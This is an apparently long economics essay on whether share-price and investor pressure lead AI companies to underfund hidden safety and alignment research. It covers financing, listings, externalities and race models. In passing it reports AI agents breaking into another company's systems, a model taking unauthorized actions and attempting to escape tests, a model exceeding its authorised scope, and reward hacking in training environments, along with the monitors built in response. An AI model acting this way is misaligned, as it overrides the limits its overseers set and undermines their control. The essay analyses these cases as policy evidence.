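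Around the same time, Anthropic loosened a 2023 promise to define its next level of safety precautions, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publishing the detailed warning-sign tests that the promise covered. Anthropic replied that it had changed the policy in October 2024 and that the current version did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The change was not really hidden, since a document on Anthropic's website showed it, and nothing suggests that Anthropic cut any research. But the case does show that a company can relax a safety rule before the rule becomes inconvenient.

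### Pauses and a shelved model in 2026

In 2026 both companies made costly safety decisions that seem to contradict the model. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). After its own incidents, Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that the company had previously argued it would have no immediate need to pause if it followed its safety rules.

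These pauses must have cost something, though neither company has published an amount. But the pauses followed embarrassing public failures, when doing nothing would also have hurt the companies. The companies used much of the time to contain and monitor their models. Fortune (2026) describes a new OpenAI system that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity and pauses the model if they can't resolve the alert in time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks attempts to escape a test. Both are sensible responses to a visible failure, so we can learn little from them about how the companies treat alignment research that nobody is asking about.

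OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain away. On 28 September it halted the model's release over concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders had not seen those tests, so OpenAI could have released the model and hoped the problem would not surface.

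Still, after the Hugging Face attack, another incident would have been especially damaging, and the researchers who objected might have gone public. Businesses also don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so this was partly about product quality. The sacrifice may also have been small, since by late October Zvi was already expecting a successor, 6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's decisions in April 2026 are better evidence against the model, because the company made them before the July disclosures and did not describe them publicly until 31 August. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers switched from training models to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each team had to meet strict criteria before resuming its earlier work. Anthropic also froze all changes to its production training environments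 for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults such as reward hacking.

A manager who wanted only to impress investors would probably not have stopped work on new features for reasons she kept secret. But most of this work also protected the company. Anthropic feared that well-resourced attackers would target its new model, Mythos, and a theft of the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, would give away its most valuable asset. It was also only weeks from filing confidentially for its stock market listing, a good time to improve security. Repairing the training environments made the models more reliable. The April effort therefore shows that Anthropic would do hidden safety work that served its own interests, which a manager with a high price weight might have put off. It doesn't show what the company would do for long-range alignment research.

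Even a company that spends heavily on safety can neglect a part of it that nobody is watching. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the fact. The office of US Rep. Casar wrote to the company that the earliest break-in happened that same April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure.

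### The delay that Anthropic announced after its listing

In November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic said it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the delay.

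If Anthropic's revenue kept rising by 45% a quarter and the six-week pause delayed all future growth by six weeks, each quarter's revenue would be about 16% lower than otherwise, or about $2.6 billion lower for a quarter like the third of 2026. The actual loss is probably much smaller, because Anthropic kept selling and improving its existing models. Still, its prospectus warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

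techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* argued that nobody outside could verify the delay, since Anthropic was the only source for both the original date and the new one. The same commentator nevertheless believed that Anthropic had postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors welcomed the delay. If they did, it would fit Bebchuk and Stole's model, in which firms spend heavily on what investors can see.

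It is also unclear how much of this effort went to alignment research. The prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason for the delay, and Amodei later added alignment. The figure of more than 100 staff covers alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards together. Long-range alignment research might have gained most of them, gained almost none, or even lost people to more urgent security work.

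### Why companies might protect alignment research anyway

Founders may care about safety for its own sake. In the earlier worked example, a manager with a price weight of 0.2 spent 28.4 on hidden safety work when the firm would have done best with 100. Suppose she also gets a personal benefit of m dollars from each dollar of harm that the work averts. Her choice then satisfies

A/√s = (1 + λkβ)/(1 − λ + m)

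With the earlier numbers, the right side is 1.5/(0.8 + m). If m is 0.7, it equals 1 and the manager spends the full 100. So a manager under pressure from the share price can still protect the work if she values averted harm enough and can tell which work averts it.

Anthropic's founders have given some evidence of such values. In a public reply reproduced by Zvi, Amodei said that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but did not release them generally until June, and probably gave up a significant part of its lead. He also said that its biological safeguards are so strict that competitors win business by advertising more permissive models. Zvi agreed that such choices were costly but thought that other considerations had forced Anthropic to make several of them. Most of these choices were also visible to customers, governments or business partners.

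A founder who cares about safety may still cut safety research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that a leading company can more easily draw the rest of the industry towards good practices. A founder who believes this has a sincere reason to take compute from alignment research when the company falls behind, because he would expect to do more for safety by being ahead. Whether he is right depends on how much influence a lead brings, which is hard for him to judge impartially if he has a fortune in shares.

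Staff can discourage cuts by speaking out or resigning. Insiders gave the accounts of shortened testing at OpenAI and of the compute its superalignment team never got. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports Jacob Coxon's public resignation in September 2026. Executives who expect departures like this may hesitate to cut a safety team's resources. But staff usually speak up after a cut, and many have valuable shares that give them a reason to stay quiet.

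Safety also helps with recruitment. Amodei wrote that many candidates joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that other companies took more interest in those practices once candidates mentioned them. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worried that candidates may name such practices to seem a good fit. Recruits also respond first to what they have heard about, which favours public practices. Experienced alignment researchers are harder to fool, since they can ask friends inside the company whether the promised compute arrived. Their ability to check is probably one of the better protections for long-range work, as long as such researchers remain scarce.

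Customer trust gives less protection. A company would lose business after a serious incident, but Anthropic warned in its prospectus that an incident at any developer could damage the whole industry, so even a careful company can suffer from a competitor's incident. Customers can reward a developer whose model behaves well today, but they can't tell whether that developer is ready for much more capable models.

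Finally, alignment research may use too little compute to be worth cutting. Halving safety's compute saved only three days in the earlier example, and a scandal could easily do more damage than a three-day delay. This is a fairly strong reason to doubt that executives would openly abolish an alignment team, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would refuse many small requests, each of which saves a little compute and attracts no attention. If the team could use three times its current budget, it may lose more through requests that executives never grant than through cuts.

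### Which records would settle the question?

The most useful evidence would be a company's monthly record of the compute and staff requested and received for each kind of safety work. If managers respond to outside pressure as the models predict, long-range alignment research should receive a smaller share when a competitor releases a better model, before a share sale, or when restrictions on selling employees' shares expire. The share for work that customers or regulators check should hold steady. If long-range alignment research kept its share through several such events, that would be good evidence that it is not especially exposed to cuts.

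Researchers should also compare alignment research with other speculative research. Some OpenAI staff complained that projects unrelated to either language models or safety got too little compute. If a company cuts long-range work on alignment and on new kinds of AI by the same proportion, its managers are impatient with distant results in general. Alignment research would be especially exposed only if it were cut by a larger proportion.

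For testing, the company could record when each model was ready, which tests the staff had planned, which they dropped and what faults appeared after release. If testing became shorter but missed no more faults than before, that would support the innocent explanation that it has become more efficient. The record of Anthropic's staff transfers should show which teams the 100 or more people left, how many joined long-range alignment research, and how many were still there a year later.

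## Do the models apply to AI companies funded by private investors?

OpenAI was still a private company, with no daily share price for its executives to raise, when it broke up its superalignment team and reportedly cut its testing time to days. Anthropic had no daily share price either until November 2026, so most of the conduct described so far took place without a stock market like the one in Stein's model.

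A private company sells shares to investors it has chosen, usually in funding rounds months or years apart. Each round depends on the company's progress since the last, an arrangement economists call *staged financing*. Between rounds nobody publishes a share price, and founders and employees can usually sell shares only when the company arranges it. A manager who can't sell has less reason to care about the current valuation.

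Private investors can also find out more. In *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, Kaplan and Strömberg studied contracts between founders and venture capital firms. The contracts let investors hold voting rights, board seats and liquidation rights separately from their share of the profits. An investor with a board seat can ask what the safety team does and what it costs. If she understands the answer, the spending is no longer hidden from her.

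The largest investors in Anthropic have less control than this. Amazon's shares carried no votes even before the listing. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) reports that after the listing Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, both without votes. Both also sell computing power to Anthropic, so they presumably know how much it buys, but not how much of that goes to safety.

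A well-informed investor may also benefit from an inflated valuation. According to The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years was half-built on a $16.8 billion paper*, about $16.8 billion of Amazon's pre-tax income in the first quarter of 2026 came from revaluing its stake in Anthropic. If Anthropic had raised its valuation by neglecting safety work, Amazon's reported profit would have risen too. New investors who know less than the existing ones may set the price in the next round.

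Employees of private companies can sometimes sell their shares too. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. So a private company can have a price weight well above zero, but only around certain dates.

### When a funding round sets the price

Suppose a founder needs to raise $10 billion. If investors value the company at $100 billion including the new money, she must give them 10% of the company. If faster revenue growth raises the valuation to $125 billion, she gives up only 8%. She therefore has a reason to improve the company's measured performance before the round, even if she never sells her own shares.

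The earlier safety example can show the effect of concentrating this pressure on one date. Suppose the manager of a listed company has a price weight of 0.05 in every quarter, while the manager of a private company has a price weight of 0.2 in the quarter before a funding round and zero in the other three. With β at 0.5, the listed company's manager spends about 71 on hidden safety work each quarter, though the best level for the firm is 100. The private company's manager spends 28 in the quarter before the round and 100 in each of the others, an average of 82.

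The private company spends more on safety over the year but loses more than twice as much value, 21.8 against 9.7, because a deep cut reaches work that is worth much more than it costs, while a shallow one removes only the least useful work. In practice, a company can't dismiss a safety team for one quarter and rehire it for the next, but it could more easily shorten the tests on a model due for release just before the funding round.

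Investors often make later payments depend on agreed targets, called milestones. Wang and Wang (2007), in *Convertibles and Milestones in Staged Financing*, cite Kaplan and Strömberg's finding that about 73% of venture fundings include an explicit condition of this kind. The largest AI deals also include milestones. Fortune (2026) reports that Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic in April, of which $30 billion depended on milestones. Amazon's commitment at about the same time included up to $20 billion tied to commercial milestones, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

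Amazon made a similar agreement with OpenAI. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's quarterly report, which says Amazon invested $15 billion and must invest another $35 billion once OpenAI either meets "specified milestones" or lists its shares. Calcbench adds that, according to the Financial Times, the milestone is artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

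None of these accounts mentions a safety milestone. A revenue milestone gives managers the same kind of reason to cut hidden work as an analyst's forecast does, with far more money at stake on a single result. But a company well above or far below the target has little to gain from a cut.

### How convertible notes discourage window dressing

Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, modelled an investor who pays for the first stage of a founder's project, looks at the early results and decides whether to pay for the second. If she abandons the project, the founder loses it, so he has a reason to make the early results look better than they are. Economists call this window dressing. In their 1997 draft, Cornelli and Yosha concluded that the founder will always window-dress if the investor holds an ordinary mixture of debt and shares.

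A convertible note, which is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares on terms agreed in advance, changes this. If the early results look poor, the investor abandons the project. If they look fair, she continues and keeps her loan, so the founder owes her a fixed sum. If they look excellent, she converts the loan into a large part of the company. Window dressing still makes the investor less likely to abandon the project, but it also makes her more likely to convert and take much of the founder's profit.

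Suppose a company will be worth $100 million if its founder can finish her project. The numbers are the author's illustration. The investor takes the early figures at face value. Honest figures have an 80% chance of looking fair and a 20% chance of looking poor. If they look poor, the investor walks away and the founder gets nothing. Dressed-up figures always look excellent. The investor holds either 40% of the shares or a $30 million note that the investor can convert into 60% of the shares. The table shows what the founder can expect, in millions of dollars.

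| What the investor holds | Honest figures | Dressed-up figures |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the shares | 48 | 60 |
| A convertible note | 56 | 40 |

With ordinary shares, the founder gains 12 by dressing up her figures because she removes the risk that the investor will leave. With the note, she loses 16 by doing so, because with honest figures she will probably owe $30 million and keep $70 million, while with excellent figures she would lose 60% of the company.

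The note stops deterring window dressing once the chance that honest figures will look poor exceeds about 43%, because the founder then does better by dressing them up and accepting the conversion. It also works less well on a founder who knows her company will be worth only $30 million. Repaying the loan would leave her with nothing, so she would rather persuade the investor to take 60% of the shares. The note's effect therefore depends heavily on its terms. Cornelli and Yosha claimed in 1997 that convertible debt would reduce window dressing, and in 2003 that an appropriately designed security would prevent it.

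Venture capital firms rely heavily on convertible securities, which they used for 93% of their investments in 2005, according to Wang and Wang. But investors may like convertibles for other reasons, so their popularity is weak evidence that they prevent window dressing. In Wang and Wang's model, the main advantage is that the investor can wait to see how the company does before deciding whether to remain a lender, become an owner or take control.

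If convertibles work this way, they could protect hidden safety spending, because cutting it is one way to make early results look better. They would not protect it when a founder expects to miss a milestone, since she then needs better figures to get the next payment.

### Do Anthropic's notes work this way?

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. On paper, these resemble the notes in the model, and they may have worked like them at first. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's 2023 revenue at $41 million, so a large investor deciding to stop paying would have been a serious threat, and nobody could be sure the notes would be worth converting.

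By 2026 neither condition held. Infobae reports that the notes convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year of the investment. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83, so each dollar invested in notes could become shares worth about $40 or $16. No plausible change in one quarter's results would have made conversion unattractive. Zvi thought investors should treat the notes as already converted.

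In the model, the founder is deterred from improving the figures because better figures can lead the investor to convert and take a large part of the company. That deterrent disappears once conversion is certain. At a fixed conversion price, the number of shares that Amazon can claim doesn't grow with the valuation, so the founders gain from any further rise and give up nothing extra.

Investors could no longer credibly threaten to abandon Anthropic either. According to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could have operated for a long time without another funding round, although its later spending commitments were much larger than its reserves.

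Amazon's reasons for converting some notes and not others also differed from those in the model. It converted part of its notes in early 2026 because of a funding round, according to The Next Web. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* explains that Amazon left others unconverted after the listing because it chose not to waive a cap on its ownership. Converting everything would have raised its stake from 14.7% to 23.8%. An investor in the model holds back because she doubts the company's prospects, and nothing suggests that Amazon doubted Anthropic's.

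The notes therefore resemble those in the model in form, but they probably gave Anthropic's founders little reason to avoid window dressing in the years when the company grew fastest. The founders would have needed some other reason to avoid it, though this is not evidence that they did any.

### Investors who hurry companies to market

Private investors can be impatient too. A venture capital firm raises money from pension funds and other institutions, and a new firm has few results to show them. In 1996 Paul Gompers proposed that young venture firms therefore rush to take their companies public, which he called grandstanding, to build a reputation before raising their next fund.

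Gompers studied 433 venture-backed companies that went public in the United States between 1978 and 1987. Those backed by young venture firms were about two years younger when they listed than those backed by established firms. Their shares also rose more on the first day, by about 13.6% on average compared with 7.3%, which means the existing owners had sold them too cheaply. Young venture firms tended to take companies public shortly before raising a new fund, and a recent listing helped their fundraising more than it helped that of established firms.

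Young venture firms may back different companies, which would explain some of these gaps, though not the timing as easily. The study did not measure research or safety spending, but a company preparing for an early listing has an obvious reason to improve the figures that buyers will see.

Grandstanding in this sense can't explain much about the largest AI companies, because Amazon and Google don't need a listing to prove themselves. OpenAI's agreement with Amazon does create a similar incentive, since a listing would oblige Amazon to pay whatever remained of the $35 billion. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* reports that OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so this incentive has not been strong enough to make OpenAI list sooner.

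### Are private firms more patient?

If daily share prices make managers myopic, private firms should invest more than similar listed ones. In a 2015 study, John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist compared listed US firms with private firms of similar size in the same industry. The private firms invested about 7% of their assets a year, compared with about 4% for the listed firms. They also raised investment much more when their opportunities improved. An early draft of the study supplied some of the evidence for Stein's model.

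Because matching can't remove every difference between the two groups, the researchers also looked at firms that listed so that existing owners could sell, rather than to raise money for new projects. These firms responded to opportunities like other private firms before they listed, and like other listed firms afterwards.

Other researchers have found the opposite. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) used US corporate tax returns, which cover private firms much more completely. After adjusting for differences between the two groups, they found that listed firms invested more, especially in research, and that firms shifted investment towards research after listing. Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard (2016) studied natural gas producers, whose investment opportunities are easy to measure because they depend on gas prices and new discoveries. Listed producers responded more strongly than private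 ones to changes in these opportunities.

The disagreement may come partly from what each study counted. Asker and colleagues measured growth in fixed assets such as buildings and machines, which leaves out most research. Viral Acharya and Zhaoxia Xu (2017) found that listed firms did more research and produced better patents than private ones in industries that depend on outside money, but found no such advantage in other industries. AI companies need enormous amounts of outside money, so listing might well increase their total research, though that larger total could still include less safety work.

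Most private firms in these studies also differ from OpenAI. They tend to have a few owners who often manage the firm themselves and never raise money at a rising valuation. Comparing public firms with these shows what happens when outside investors barely matter, but OpenAI has depended on outside investors for years.

Shai Bernstein's 2015 study of innovation comes closer. Among US firms that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, he compared those that completed the listing with those that withdrew. Weaker firms might be more likely to withdraw, so he used the Nasdaq's movement in the two months after each filing. A falling market leads some firms to stay private for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

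Over the next five years, firms that went public produced about as many patents as they otherwise would have, but the patents were less original. Later patents cited them about 40% less. Some of the best inventors left, and those who stayed did less original work. The firms made up for part of the loss by hiring new inventors and buying companies with good patents.

An outsider who only counted patents would have missed the decline. The pattern fits the prediction that pressure shifts effort from work outsiders can't judge to work they can count. It also fits the simpler explanation that inventors left because they could finally sell their shares. Bernstein found a smaller decline where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had a more secure job, which suggests that pressure on managers was at least part of the cause. Alignment researchers could also leave an AI company because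 they can finally sell their shares, even if nobody has cut their budget.

Injury records provide the only direct evidence on safety. Jonathan Cohn, Nicole Nestoriak and Malcolm Wardlaw (2021) studied private-equity buyouts, in which an investment firm buys a listed company and takes it off the stock market. They tracked injury rates at individual sites before and after the buyouts and compared them with rates at similar sites elsewhere. Injuries fell by about 11% to 15% and stayed lower.

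This result is surprising because buyouts usually leave a company with a lot more debt, and Cohn and Wardlaw had earlier found more injuries at firms with more debt. Leaving the stock market may have helped enough to outweigh the effect of the added debt. However, a buyout also brings new owners and often new managers, who may run the company better. Private-equity owners plan to resell within a few years, so they aren't especially patient, but they can see much more of what happens inside the company than ordinary shareholders can, and a poor safety record could lower the price they get.

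Private ownership does not always make a firm safer. Atul Gupta and colleagues found that deaths among short-stay patients at US nursing homes rose by about a tenth after private-equity firms bought the homes. Patients find it hard to judge care, and the government pays for much of it regardless of quality. The new owners could see what care they were cutting, but others bore most of the harm.

These studies give some reason to expect that listing on a stock exchange reduces work that outsiders can't judge, even if it increases total research. They don't show that staying private would protect alignment research at a company that keeps raising money.

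### The 2026 listings

Google and Meta had been publicly traded for years before the AI boom, and two more AI developers went public in 2026. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, or $85.7 billion including the extra shares its banks later sold, according to The Tech Portal. At the offer price, the company was worth about $1.77 trillion. Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from suppliers and other companies.

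The table shows how a listing changes the conditions in Stein's model.

| Condition | Private company | Listed company |
|---|---|---|
| When investors set a price | At funding rounds and arranged share sales | Every trading day |
| When insiders can sell | When the company allows it | On most days, once temporary restrictions end |
| What most buyers know | Confidential figures, if they ask for them | What the company publishes |
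| How reliable the figures are | It depends on what investors demand | Auditors check the annual accounts, and false statements can lead to lawsuits |

Frequent prices and freedom to sell strengthen the temptation. The Tech Portal reports that most of Anthropic's existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days before selling, and the co-founders and other large holders up to 365. But about 3.6 billion shares, worth roughly $300 billion at the offer price, can be sold sooner. Many buyers will also know little about the company beyond what it publishes. Fox Business reported that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary savers (Revell 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

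The founders' own sales give them only a small price weight so far. Each planned to sell about $250 million of shares in the offering, according to Mint, which is little more than 1% of a stake worth $20 billion. In the worked example, a manager with a price weight of 0.01 would spend 93 on hidden safety work instead of 100. The founders' price weight could rise a lot when the restrictions end, because they can sell or give away up to 98% of their shares before they lose their special vote. That vote protects them from being removed over a low share price, but they could still have to raise more money at a low price.

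Audited accounts and legal liability have the opposite effect. A listed company can't easily invent revenue, and US law makes it liable for a materially false statement in its prospectus even if the investor can't prove it intended to deceive. Executives who might have exaggerated in a private pitch have to be more careful.

These protections apply mainly to what a company says. In 2024 the US Supreme Court ruled that the main federal rule against securities fraud does not cover pure silence, although a company may not leave out a fact if the omission makes its other statements misleading. Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for safety research, so a later cut would not contradict any published number. Auditors confirm how much a company spent, not whether it spent the money on the right research. More reliable profit figures could even make matters worse if investors still can't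 judge the hidden work, as Edmans, Heinle and Huang's model predicts.

Anthropic's convertible notes had made its net profit almost useless to investors. Accounting rules treat a rise in the notes' value as a loss, so $72.4 billion of the company's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of 2026 came from the increase in its valuation, according to Hindustan Times. Investors had to look at revenue and operating profit instead. As the notes turn into shares, net profit will become more informative, and managers may feel more pressure to improve it.

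Analysts also disagree widely about what Anthropic is worth. The Tech Portal mentions one estimate of $92 a share and another of $155, though the second is for two years ahead. When investors are this uncertain, each new set of results can change their estimates a lot, so the company is more tempted to improve those results.

It is much too early to tell how listing has affected safety work at Anthropic or xAI. Bernstein followed firms for five years, and Anthropic's restrictions on share sales will not all end until November 2027. The training delay that Anthropic announced in November came too soon after the listing to show the listing's effect.

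OpenAI could be a comparison while it stays private. If Anthropic's hidden safety work declined around the dates when insiders became free to sell their shares, and OpenAI's did not, going public would be a likely cause. But with only two companies, a security incident at either company or a new model from a competitor could produce the same difference. SpaceX will be harder still to study, because xAI's spending is mixed with the costs of rockets and satellites.

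## Is the underinvestment caused by short horizons or by harm that falls on others?

Short horizons and harm that falls on others can both reduce safety spending at the same firm, so it helps to measure their effects separately. The *horizon gap* is the difference between the amount a manager spends on safety and the amount that would be best for the firm's owners. The *externality gap* is the difference between the amount that would be best for the owners and the amount that would be best for everyone. A manager who stopped caring about the share price would close the horizon gap but leave the externality gap unchanged.

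### How large are the two gaps?

In the earlier worked example, spending s on safety averted losses of 2A√s to the firm, with A equal to 10. Suppose the spending also averts losses to other people, so that the total benefit is 2B√s. If the firm captures a share φ of that benefit, then A = φB. The ideal budget for society is B², where the last dollar spent averts one dollar of total losses. The owners want to spend only A², which equals φ²B². Owners who bear half of the losses therefore want a quarter of the ideal budget, and owners who bear a tenth want a hundredth.

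The best budget for society is 400 if φ is 0.5 (so B is 20) and 10,000 if φ is 0.1 (so B is 100). In both cases, the manager, with a price weight of 0.2, still spends 28.4, and the owners would prefer 100. The table also shows what the same manager would spend if the firm bore all the harm. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the net gain is the harm averted, to anyone, minus the spending.

| Who sets the budget | Spending (φ = 0.5) | Net gain (φ = 0.5) | Spending (φ = 0.1) | Net gain (φ = 0.1) |
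|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager who cares about the share price | 28.4 | 185 | 28.4 | 1,038 |
| Patient owners | 100 | 300 | 100 | 1,900 |
| The same manager, if the firm bore all the harm | 114 | 313 | 2,844 | 7,822 |
| Someone who counts all the harm | 400 | 400 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

When φ is 0.5, closing the horizon gap raises spending by 72, and then closing the externality gap raises it by another 300. The first increase has a slightly larger net benefit, 115 against 100, because it funds the most valuable of the missing safety work. When φ is 0.1, closing the horizon gap has a net benefit of 862, and closing the externality gap has one of 8,100. Which gap matters more therefore depends heavily on φ, whose value is assumed here. The dollar amounts also depend on the square-root form used for the returns to safety work, and both gaps would be smaller if those returns fell faster.

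### What share of the harm would an AI company bear?

An AI developer probably captures a fairly large share of the benefit of preventing everyday errors, because customers will pay for a more reliable model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modelled a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency will pay more for a safer model. But the supplier has to bargain over the fee and keeps only part of the value of its safety work, so it may still spend too little on safety. Tsoy did not model catastrophes.

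Limited liability caps shareholders' losses at the value of their shares, however much harm the company does. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so an accident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of harm. If it also destroyed the $1.75 trillion that Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading, the company's shareholders would bear about 15% of the total. If the accident killed everyone in the United States, shareholders would bear about 0.05%.

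The share price may barely reflect the worst outcome. Zvi remarked that Anthropic's shares and its bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor can't escape that outcome by holding other assets, so she has little reason to pay less for shares in a company that makes it more likely.

Insurance could raise φ. An insurer that had to pay the victims would charge a careful company less, and the lower premium would show up in this year's profit. But CBS News reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, the company also said that the AI insurance market was in its early stages and that Anthropic might be unable to get some kinds of coverage. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* cites a Financial Times report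 that OpenAI had secured only about $300 million of coverage for new AI risks. A company also has little reason to insure against harm it would never have to pay for.

Competitors lower φ further. Anthropic told investors that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If a competitor's accident might ruin Anthropic, Anthropic's own precautions protect less of its future profit. An accident at Anthropic might also ruin competitors, and Anthropic's owners have no reason to count those losses.

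*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. If judges accepted that argument, developers might have to pay for dangerous conduct before a disaster used up their assets, which would give them more reason to invest in safety. But victims have to identify who harmed them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

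### Why harm to others could matter more

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) estimated how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. He started from the same $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per head.

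Jones then allowed for the possibility that spending does little to reduce the risk. In his baseline, the risk is 1% over ten years, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove only a quarter. The best budget is still 15.8% of GDP a year. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending could do little about it.

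One per cent of US GDP is about $290 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. No company would spend on that scale for its owners' sake, however patient they were. Jones's model includes neither impatience nor pressure to impress investors. Its large budgets come from the value of people's lives, which shareholders can't collect. Jones counted only people alive today, and Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on catastrophic risks.

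Jones's estimate is weakest on how much safety spending reduces risk, because he assumed a range of values for this and did not measure it. If alignment research lacks good ideas rather than funds, the externality gap in dollars could be much smaller than his figures suggest.

Competition gives even patient companies a reason to neglect safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race to the bottom, in which each company cuts safety to improve its position until winning is barely worthwhile. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out a formal version by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In this model, a company that takes less care is more likely to build the technology first, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins.

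The temptation to cut safety depends on enmity, the model's term for how bad it would be for a company if a competitor won. Suppose two evenly matched companies are both perfectly safe, and one could cut its safety to 80% to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. (The numbers are the author's illustration.) If losing is as bad for that company as a disaster, cutting safety raises its chance of a good outcome from 50% to 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%, so it cuts safety. If a safe win by the competitor is as good for it as its own, cutting safety lowers its chance of a good outcome from 100% to 86%, so it stays perfectly safe.

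In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and they also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. An experimental game is very different from corporate budgeting, but the result suggests that competition can lead people to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much each motive contributes. In his model, three companies race from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. If all three instead followed the same rule, chosen to maximize their combined profits, they would take 69 months and the chance would fall to 6%.

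A racing company accepts another month's delay only if the delay lowers the accumulated hazard by at least 0.083, roughly an 8% chance of catastrophe. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this threshold. Another 0.005 comes from each company ignoring the other companies' losses. The remaining 0.075 comes from the chance to win a commercial prize by arriving early. One company can win the prize only if the others lose it, so this part also reflects harm that falls on others.

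Gan's figures are illustrative, and part of the result follows from how he set up the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and he adjusted the value of arriving early until the companies raced at the speed he had assumed. His common rule serves only the companies' own profits, so the model leaves out the harm to everyone else.

### Why short horizons matter too

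Some AI accidents would ruin the developer as well as harm strangers. If Anthropic is worth $1.75 trillion, a 1% yearly chance of ruin costs its owners an average of $17.5 billion a year. Safety work that cut the chance to 0.9% would be worth $1.75 billion a year to them. The compute for Anthropic's safety research costs about $540 million a year, by the earlier rough estimate. Nobody knows whether more spending would lower the risk by that much, but patient, entirely selfish owners could easily want a larger budget. Owners can have a lot at stake even when φ is small, because φ is small when other people have much more at stake than they do.

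Patience can also help companies avoid a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The firms may therefore hold back, even though they care only about their own profits.

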